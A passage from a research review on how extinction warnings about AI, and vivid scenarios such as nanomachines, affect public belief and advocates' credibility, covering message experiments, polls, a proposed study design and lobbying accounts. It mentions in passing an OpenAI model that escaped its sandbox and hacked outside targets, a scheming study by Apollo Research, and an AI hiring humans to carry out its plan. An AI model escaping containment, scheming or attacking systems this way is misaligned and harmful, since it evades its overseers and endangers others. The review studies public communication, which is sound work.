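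Hoes wrote in an online announcement of the paper that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts the finding but strongly objects to the phrase. The phrase is a small example of the association with science fiction that worries critics of nanotechnology scenarios, but Hoes was referring to headlines about extinction in general.

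These studies have two limits as evidence about advocates. The headlines imitated a famous newspaper, so readers may have trusted them more than they would trust a campaigner. Each person also saw five items at once, so the results cannot separate the effects of mentioning different ways of killing people.

Longer texts change some opinions but not others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large harms from AI. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively than before and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit some change than no change, were about 147,000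 for the first result and about 37 for the second.

The packet evidently made people think worse of AI, but it was unclear whether it persuaded them that humans might lose control of AI, the claim that matters most to people who warn of extinction. The questions about control also differed between the two surveys, so they could have missed a real change. Another 718 people read calmer explanatory texts about AI, some of which described it in human terms. Those descriptions made little difference to their opinions, and Hou and colleagues concluded that content may matter more than wording. Changing how AI kills people in a scenario changes its content, so it may affect opinions more than rewording would.

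Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a larger effect from shorter texts. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four readings about AI risk, which took three minutes on average. He then asked how the reading had changed their concern. Seventy-nine percent said it had made them more concerned, including 21 percent who said much more. He did not ask about their concern before the reading, and there was no control group. Asking people how much a text affected them encourages them to say that it did, so the 79 percent figure mainly shows that few people objected to what they read.

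Wilson's four texts were a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how an AI could interpret its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story about humans gradually losing control. The story scored highest and the explanation of goals scored lowest. This fits the idea that people respond to a sequence of events they can imagine, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

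Wilson also reported an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228, which he interpreted as a moderate effect of the texts on concern. In this analysis, *f* measures how much the four texts' effects differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people. With 100 people in four groups, an *f* of around 0.17 would be typical even if the texts had identical effects, so the study provides almost no evidence that the choice of text matters.

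Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the book that Nate Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely without interference.

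The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
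|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits the theory of inferential distance but doesn't test it, because nobody at the event heard a short version. The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unimpressed, the figures overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt some pressure to agree. Soares, as the speaker, also had an interest in the result.

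None of these studies found that extinction warnings reduced people's belief in the danger on average. Research on climate change gives a reason to look beyond averages. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley students believed that the world is just and people get what they deserve. The students then read an article about global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. The catastrophic ending made students who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical that global warming was real.

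In a second experiment with 45 people, Feinberg and Willer used a word puzzle to prime some of them with the idea of a just world, then showed everyone a frightening video about the climate. The primed participants became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. The samples are small, and results from small samples often fail to replicate. But if the same thing happened with AI, the average response to a warning could hide a group of people whom it had driven away.

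One of the AI experiments partly tests whether frightening messages drive people into denial. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or, in the control group, none. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One article dealt only with the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from the dangers to the efforts. The article about the dangers alone raised perceived risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's, and that share should have grown if fear had driven a large group into denial.

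### From belief to action

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to measure what would move people to act. This is the test that critics of extinction messages are most likely to cite. It covered 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages and asked which was most and which was least compelling. A message's score depends on how often people pick it as most compelling compared with how often they pick it as least compelling. Because people have to choose, the method avoids the common problem of respondents rating everything highly. The researchers then weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

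Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the results section it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

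Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is a strong sample, but three messages are very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the score for its whole theme. People picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A badly written message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

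The method also gives only relative scores, so one of the six themes would come last even if all of them moved people strongly. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that avoided this problem by asking about 16 worries one at a time. The survey, also from October 2025, questioned 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. The average respondent was at least "somewhat concerned" about 15 of the worries, including superintelligence. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most, and superintelligence was outside the top four, much as existential risk did badly in the forced choice.

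Jobs was the theme people found most compelling in the message test, but it may not mobilise them either. In focus groups, people said how much they cared about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the CAIS statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides connected with chatbots spread in August 2025. The researchers warn that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political interest.

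The weapons theme is relevant to the dispute over nanotechnology because it suggests that people respond better to a recognisable means of killing than to extinction in the abstract, as one would expect if concrete images matter. But weapons of mass destruction are mostly something people use on one another, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute part of the score to current worries about global security. The message appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

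The other studies measured intentions more than actions. In the Oxford experiment, all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences between them. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers of the frightening or hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action by asking whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results.

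People may support a policy without accepting the argument for it. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups on AI risk in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July participants supported six proposed safety policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of those policies might therefore lose little if they fail to persuade people about extinction.

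*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries and found that they affected belief, willingness to share information and effort differently. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most. No intervention made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. The study did not repeat Feinberg and Willer's design, so its results don't settle whether frightening messages increase scepticism among people who believe in a just world.

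### Trust in the writer

Only the Oxford dissertation measured whether people found the message credible. Readers judged the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, and Johanna concluded that this partly offset the effect of fear on their sense of the risk. The model of a source of unknown reliability also predicts that belief rises and credibility falls after an unlikely claim.

All three articles claimed that AI could lead to catastrophe, through misuse or through systems that escape human control, so the difference in credibility came from something else in them. Tone is the obvious candidate, but a reader who campaigns on AI risk pointed out that there was only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the texts could be responsible. The estimate of how much credibility mattered is also weaker than the rest, since people who already thought the risk was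 low may have rated the article less credible for that reason. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

The credibility measured was an article's, and nobody tested whether any effect spread to its author's other claims. The Existential Risk Observatory found that people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, so the same scenario may damage an advocate's credibility less in a newspaper than in a video.

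Engagious came closest to testing whether catastrophe sounds like fiction. In July it used a script to tell people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious thought the script had not made catastrophe seem plausible and that people had heard it as conjecture.

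In the August script, an account of a real incident replaced the three executives. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable effect. Participants no longer treated future dangers as implausible scaremongering, and they began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

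The films came up in the round that worked better, which suggests that a warning can succeed even when it reminds people of science fiction. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and Engagious suggested that this gave people a familiar point of reference. Perhaps a comparison with science fiction does less harm when the speaker makes it first, or when a real event has made the fiction seem less remote. An advocate who described nanomachines would have no such event to point to.

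The memo gives no sample sizes or scores, and nobody randomly assigned people to the two scripts. The scripts also differed in other ways. In August, for example, Engagious dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber and used the argument that it is dehumanising. The result is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to run an experiment.

### The missing experiment

Of the nine studies, only the Oxford dissertation measured credibility formally, and none of them varied the kill mechanism.

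| Study | People | Compared with | Belief in the danger | Action or support | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | Their own earlier answers | Yes | Views on regulation | Trust in types of media only |
| AI Impacts | about 570 | Earlier answers and a decoy argument | Yes | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | A group that saw no headlines | Yes | Petition | No |
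| Johanna | 1,200 | A group that read no article | Yes | Policy support, intentions | Credibility of the article |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 read the warning | Their own earlier answers | Partly | No | No |
| Wilson | 100 | Nothing | Self-reported change | Self-reported change | No |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Their own earlier answers | Yes | Whether it should be a global priority | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Messages on other subjects | No | Which message is most compelling | No |
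| Engagious | Not stated | An earlier script | Informally | Policy support | Informally |

An experiment to settle whether nanotechnology scenarios damage credibility would randomly assign people to read one of five versions of an article by the same invented author. Four versions would argue that AI could kill every human being. One would describe self-copying nanomachines, another an engineered virus, and a third the seizure of power and water systems. The fourth would name no mechanism and use the space to develop the general argument. The fifth version would discuss AI without mentioning extinction, to measure how much readers trust the author when nothing alarming comes up. If all four extinction articles lowered trust equally compared with the fifth version, the cause would be the subject of extinction itself.

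The mechanism paragraphs should match in length, detail and tone. Each needs several wordings, so that one clumsy sentence can't pull down a whole group's results, as the therapist message did for the mental health theme. Half the readers in each mechanism group should see the story presented as a prediction, and the other half as the least an AI could do. That would show whether Yudkowsky's defence of his example works when people read the two together.

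The researchers would then measure three things. For belief in the mechanism, they would ask whether a superintelligence could carry out the plan. For the main claim, they would ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century. Trust needs more care, because people are often polite about a writer when someone asks them for a rating. It would be better to see whether they rely on the author when the subject changes. Readers could estimate how much cybercrime will grow in the next five years, see the author's estimate, and then revise their own. The weight they give the author is

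*w* = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (author's estimate − first estimate).

A reader who starts at 20 percent, learns that the author expects 60 percent, and moves to 30 percent has moved a quarter of the way, which gives the author a weight of 0.25. A lower average weight among readers of the nanomachine version would be evidence of spillover. Inviting participants to sign a petition or donate a small part of their payment would also measure whether they act.

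The sample has to be large, because two versions of the same warning will probably differ less than a warning differs from no warning. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines moved people by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. If answers on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, that is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose the difference between nanomachines and a virus is half as large, or *d* = 0.12. The number of people needed in each group is about

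*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*².

Here *z*₁ sets how often the experiment would report a difference that isn't there, and *z*₂ how often it would miss one that is. If the researchers allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, divided among the three outcomes, *z*₁ is 2.39. If they want a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference, *z*₂ is 1.28. Then

*n* = 2(2.39 + 1.28)² / 0.12² ≈ 1,870,

or about 9,400 people in five groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents, about $1.57 each, and at that rate the whole sample would cost about $15,000, though a longer questionnaire would cost more.

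Detecting a difference in belief in the mechanism should take far fewer people, since that difference is probably larger. If 40 percent of readers thought the nanomachine plan possible and 55 percent thought the virus plan possible, about 300 people in each group would be enough. The other two outcomes therefore determine how large the experiment must be. If it found no difference in trust with 1,870 people in each group, the true difference would probably be less than an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and advocates could choose their examples on other grounds.

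A sample of the public doesn't show how chemists or legislative aides would react, and their reactions matter at least as much to the dispute. Researchers would have to recruit them separately, and both groups are small. An experiment in which 150 aides read about nanomachines and 150 read about a virus, with the usual 5 percent false-positive rate, could reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation. That is larger than the effect of the catastrophe headlines on Hoes and Gilardi's readers.

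## Surveys of what the public believes about AI extinction

Polls can't show how a warning changes minds, but they do show what people believe when nobody has just tried to persuade them. If unbelievable mechanisms such as nanotechnology had turned the public against the warnings, we would expect many people to reject the idea that AI could cause extinction, and at least some of them to give those mechanisms as a reason.

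### Reasons for rejecting the CAIS statement

Soon after CAIS published its statement, Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that does research for charities and their funders, showed it to 2,407 American adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, the think tank estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed and 26 percent disagreed.

People can agree that a risk deserves priority and still think it unlikely, so Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent, and a long tail of high answers raised the mean to 26 percent. But the most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of respondents said there was no chance.

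These numbers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier poll, conducted in April by Rethink Priorities (2023), people chose from a scale of words, and about 66 percent called extinction "not at all likely". The April questions covered the next 10 and 50 years, which may explain part of the gap. Some people may also choose "not at all likely" on a scale of words but enter 5 percent when asked for a number.

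*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities then grouped the explanations by theme for the 342 people who disagreed. One explanation could count under several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
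| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The 23.4 percent who rejected extinction come to about 80 people, or 7 percent of everyone in the survey. This figure understates disbelief, since other people surely doubted extinction but gave a different reason, or agreed with the statement despite their doubts.

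About ten people mentioned science fiction. Those whom Rethink Priorities quotes blamed films and television, and one thought that people who worry watch too many sci-fi movies. None of the quoted comments mentions nanotechnology, an engineered virus or any other weapon an AI might use. The count is probably a little low, because the researchers went by what each comment explicitly said. For example, a comment dismissing "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis" appears under the theme of control. Even if the true number were three times as high, science fiction would still be a minor reason.

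A few people had the opposite complaint, that nobody had told them how AI could kill everyone. Two wrote that an AI couldn't do so without a physical body, and another asked why people couldn't just switch the computer off. An advocate who describes no mechanism leaves these objections unanswered. Whatever its faults, Yudkowsky's passage does answer the one about a body, since his AI starts with an internet connection and hires people to do the physical work.

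The survey is weaker evidence on nanotechnology than it may seem, because the CAIS statement describes no mechanism and so gave people no reason to comment on one. The statement does mention pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison, which probably inflated the first row of the table. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may supply a respectable one afterwards. For example, someone who finds the idea silly might well write that climate change is more urgent.

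### What people name without a prompt

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and gave them no list to choose from. It estimated that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 25 percent asteroids or other cosmic events. Only 9 percent would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters.

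In 2023, the polling firm YouGov gave British people a list and let them choose up to three items. About 17 percent chose AI or robots, nearly twice the share in the survey where people wrote their own answers. The change of method should have lowered the figure, because people chose about two items each from the list, while nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three. The share for climate change was lower in YouGov's poll, at 38 percent.

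Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, and calls both speculative. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own, though they find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The second explanation would support part of the critics' case, since it means the subject embarrasses people. But it wouldn't show that nanomachines are the reason, because the embarrassment could also come from films like *The Terminator*.

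Americans gave similar answers to a list in August 2025. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55 percent of 1,128 adults chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic and 16 percent robots or AI. Three percent chose a zombie apocalypse and 2 percent an alien invasion, so the public does not class AI with pure fantasy.

Lists like this treat AI and pandemics as separate causes, although in many advocates' scenarios an AI causes the pandemic. Someone who expects an AI to release an engineered virus could choose either. The British study had separate categories for man-made pandemics and for technology other than AI, but none for nanotechnology, so its results would not show whether anyone wrote down nanomachines.

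A limit of three choices also distorts comparisons between groups. In the American poll, 18 percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. But 56 percent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, while only 12 percent of Republicans did. When pollsters ask about AI by itself, Democrats are more worried than Republicans.

### Believing it and ranking it low

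In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes people who think AI will make their lives worse. Only 31 percent were confident that it would benefit humanity. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the same survey ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

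They also found that women and people with lower incomes worried more about AI. They think people who already feel the system is failing them see AI as one more part of that system. If so, much of the public's distrust of AI has little to do with arguments about extinction, good or bad.

AI may since have moved up the list. In 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll covered all five of Seismic's countries but also ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, so the two results don't measure a trend. Some respondents could also have taken "AI development" to mean job losses, and others extinction.

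*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted the same summer for the magazine The Argument. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25 percent who thought extinction was likely but did not list AI made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

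These voters are numerous, and they resemble Carlsmith in the years when he accepted the argument but felt no alarm. A less fanciful example might make the danger feel more real to them. But the fanciful example can't be keeping them from believing in the danger, because they already believe in it.

### Polls in 2026

Since 2023 YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might end the human race. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults and reported that 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure fell to 43 percent by November, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36 percent a year later, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then recorded an increase between March and June 2025.

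Liberals account for nearly all of the rise in concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023. The share of conservatives is about the same, at 44 percent compared with 45 percent in 2023.

Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026 and got very different answers.

| Source | Date | Question | Answer |
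|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% yes |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | Is there a risk that AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds see a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
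| ABC News | October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The September and October figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Public opinion can't have swung by 40 points in three weeks, so most of the gap between 73 and 33 percent must come from the wording of the questions.

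"Concerned" is ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent may say they are very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, or not concerned because it is so unlikely. Quinnipiac's question also asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to accept, while ABC's required people to call the risk high. Critics who say the public finds extinction absurd can cite the 33 percent, and advocates who say the public already agrees with them can cite the 73 percent.

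Of the risks for which ABC reports results, extinction was the one the fewest people rated high. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Forty percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans called the risk of extinction high. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which may partly explain the gap, though this wasn't tested in the poll.

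People may also worry more about a named threat than a general one. In another 2026 survey, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone who worries about AI should share that concern, since AI is a technology, yet 44 percent of conservatives and 61 percent of liberals worried about AI in the other survey. The two surveys had different samples and may have been months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it matches the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found when they added the invasion of Poland.

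### Who would do the harm

Quinnipiac came closest to asking how AI might kill people. It asked whether Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 percent chose humans while 33 percent chose the agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans do worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

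The question concerns who is responsible, and either answer could involve a virus or a nanomachine. But the result complicates any comparison between virus and nanomachine stories. A story about an engineered virus easily becomes a story about a terrorist with a chatbot, which is the danger that more people fear. In Yudkowsky's nanomachine story, an AI is in charge throughout. If a virus story did better in a message test, it might be because readers imagined a human villain. Researchers would have to make sure that readers of both versions understood that the AI was acting for itself.

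Quinnipiac's results also suggest that distrust of a prominent source does not always spill over to the warning itself. Seventy-four percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom have warned publicly about extinction. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent must hold both views. This is somewhat reassuring for advocates, though many of these people may have got their fear from someone else.

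### Why a poll cannot identify the cause

The nanomachine scenario's effect on public opinion depends on how many people have heard it and what share of them it turned against the broader warning. If 5 percent of adults had heard it and it put off a fifth of them, it would account for 1 percentage point of the 26 percent who disagreed with the CAIS statement. Even if it had put off all of them, it would account for 5 points. None of these polls reports how many people have heard the scenario, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the damage is large or negligible.

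The calculation also has to include people who heard about the scenario secondhand, for instance from a journalist's article mocking the passage.

Asking people whether they had heard of the scenario would give a figure for *e*, but not for *c*. If half of those who knew the scenario disagreed with the CAIS statement, compared with a quarter of everyone else, the scenario might have put them off. But sceptics might also have been more likely to hear of it, perhaps because they passed it around as a joke.

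The bias could also go in the opposite direction. In the late 2024 poll that MarketingProfs reported, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Those people are also the most likely to have come across Yudkowsky's passage. A pollster might therefore find that people who knew about the nanomachines were more worried than average, even if the passage had made each of them less worried.

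Survey trends don't show whether the passage affected public concern either. YouGov's figures begin ten months after Yudkowsky published it in June 2022, so they include no measurement from before it. Concern then fell for a year and a half and rose again, while the passage stayed the same and AI systems, news coverage and party politics all changed. An explanation based on the passage would also have to account for why liberals became so much more worried after 2023 and conservatives did not.

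## What advocates report from meetings with lawmakers

No survey appears to have asked lawmakers about nanomachines, and most of the evidence on how they react to extinction warnings comes from campaigners' accounts of their own meetings. Transcripts and news reports of public sessions add some evidence from other sources. On the whole, lawmakers took the warnings more calmly than advocates and some of the lawmakers' own staff had predicted. These sources contain very little about nanomachines, because people who lobby lawmakers seem to leave them out.

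### A laugh at the White House

On 30 March 2023 a reporter at the White House press briefing raised a warning by Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". The reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on the reporter's delivery. When he said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, she replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place.

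News coverage led with Karine Jean-Pierre's laugh. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...* (Asher, 2023), in the Independent, identified the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News.

The exchange shows that the warning could draw laughter in 2023, but it is poor evidence against nanotechnology scenarios, because Doocy's question didn't mention how people would be killed. It also isn't clear what people were laughing at, since asking whether the death of everyone on Earth "does not sound good" is itself a joke. Moments earlier, Doocy had asked about an open letter in which, as he put it, a thousand of the world's smartest people warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The transcript records no laughter there, and Jean-Pierre gave a full answer about the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The letter's many signatories, its milder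 claim, or Doocy's more serious delivery could explain the difference.

### Congressional staff in 2023

A few weeks later Akash, an advocate who posts on LessWrong as Orpheus16 and was then working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, went to Washington to talk to congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes about 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June.

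He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most people he asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. In a later comment he said that before GPT-4, many of them had believed they would look crazy if they raised extinction with policymakers, and that he still didn't know how true this had been. Fear of losing credibility had evidently kept people from meeting with policymakers, so they hadn't learned whether the fear was justified.

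Akash had half expected staffers to tell him that extinction risk sounded like sci-fi. Most had no firm opinion and were glad to meet someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some said they were already worried about AIs like Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Science fiction had made those staffers more receptive to his concerns, as it may have done with participants in the Engagious focus groups.

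His message was milder than Yudkowsky's. He included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and rarely made them his main point. He said he would emphasise them more if he did it again. Staffers were therefore willing to listen to someone who mentioned extinction among other risks, but we can't tell from his meetings how they would have taken a detailed story about an AI killing everybody.

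Akash counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help with legislation, or 6 to 8 percent of his meetings. Many others seemed worried but had no plans to work on the problem, and told him they were glad someone else was thinking about it. Many voters in Jain's survey were also worried but had no plans to work on it.

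Akash also pointed out that staffers have to be kind to visitors and would never tell him that he had given them a worse impression of AI safety. A commenter who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 said that the members of Congress with the least power are the easiest to meet, and that their staff are there partly to make people feel heard. The commenter also asked why Akash had not mentioned committees, whose chairs largely decide which bills advance. If the commenter is right, an advocate could hold 70 friendly meetings without reaching anyone whose doubts would matter.

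In December 2023 Hodan Omaar, a sceptic and policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, gave a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the Financial Times. Omaar argued that such language is more about conveying a story than facts. She compared the fear of such AI with the worry, which some physicists had indulged, that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Switzerland, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

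In her statement to senators, Omaar wrote that policymakers can't know which experts are right about the risk. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would watch for the arrival of AGI. The routes to catastrophe she described were an AI that launches weapons or refuses to, a malicious person who uses AI to design a pathogen, and AI that upsets nuclear deterrence. She did not mention nanomachines. According to a survey of experts she cited, critics had attacked the original scenarios of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the replacements were mostly informal, so it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible.

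This is a different problem from the one leplen feared. Sceptics can use a strange mechanism against advocates, but they can also use the lack of an agreed one. An advocate who dropped nanomachines without replacing them would still be open to Omaar's complaint.

### How ControlAI builds its pitch

The fullest account comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the British Parliament, has published two reports on her meetings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers her meetings up to mid-May 2025 and explains the pitch in detail. At least four in five of the parliamentarians she met knew AI mainly as a chatbot they had occasionally tried. An MP typically has only three to five staff, who spend most of their time on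 constituents' problems.

She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk". The listener will immediately ask "How so?", and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Scenarios about an AI escaping containment or a superintelligence turning out to be misaligned can seem abrupt at that stage, which she links to inferential distance.

Instead, García Martínez quotes the CAIS statement and hands over the list of signatories. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the scientists behind modern AI, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on the list. She says that she was surprised too when she first saw the names, and that she asked herself what was worrying these people.

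She spends the middle of the meeting answering that question. She explains that developers grow AI systems from data and do not write them line by line, so even they understand little of what happens inside. She adds that companies are building agents that act on their own, as well as tools. Her evidence includes *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Apollo Research, which is accompanied by a video of under two minutes and an article in The Times. She also quotes a British cabinet minister, Peter Kyle, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

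She then argues that AI should meet the safety standards that already apply to bridges, medicines and aircraft. She warns that the conversation may drift to the example itself, and a 45-minute meeting leaves no time for that. leplen had the same complaint about nanotechnology, and a listener who wanted to argue about chemistry would presumably be harder to bring back to AI than one who wanted to talk about bridges.

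This order of events affects the speaker's credibility. García Martínez's opening claim is that certain people signed a statement, which the lawmaker can check by reading the page in front of them, so her own reliability is hardly at stake. In the model of a source of unknown reliability, the lawmaker might start with little trust in her but probably trusts Hinton much more, and the extinction claim comes from him. By the time she describes anything unfamiliar in her own words, she has already said several things that turned out to be true.

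Citing authorities doesn't work on everyone, as Engagious found with its conservative participants. The CAIS list includes the heads of AI companies, and some British parliamentarians suspected them of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez's answers to this and to other common objections were:

| What lawmakers or staff said | Her reply |
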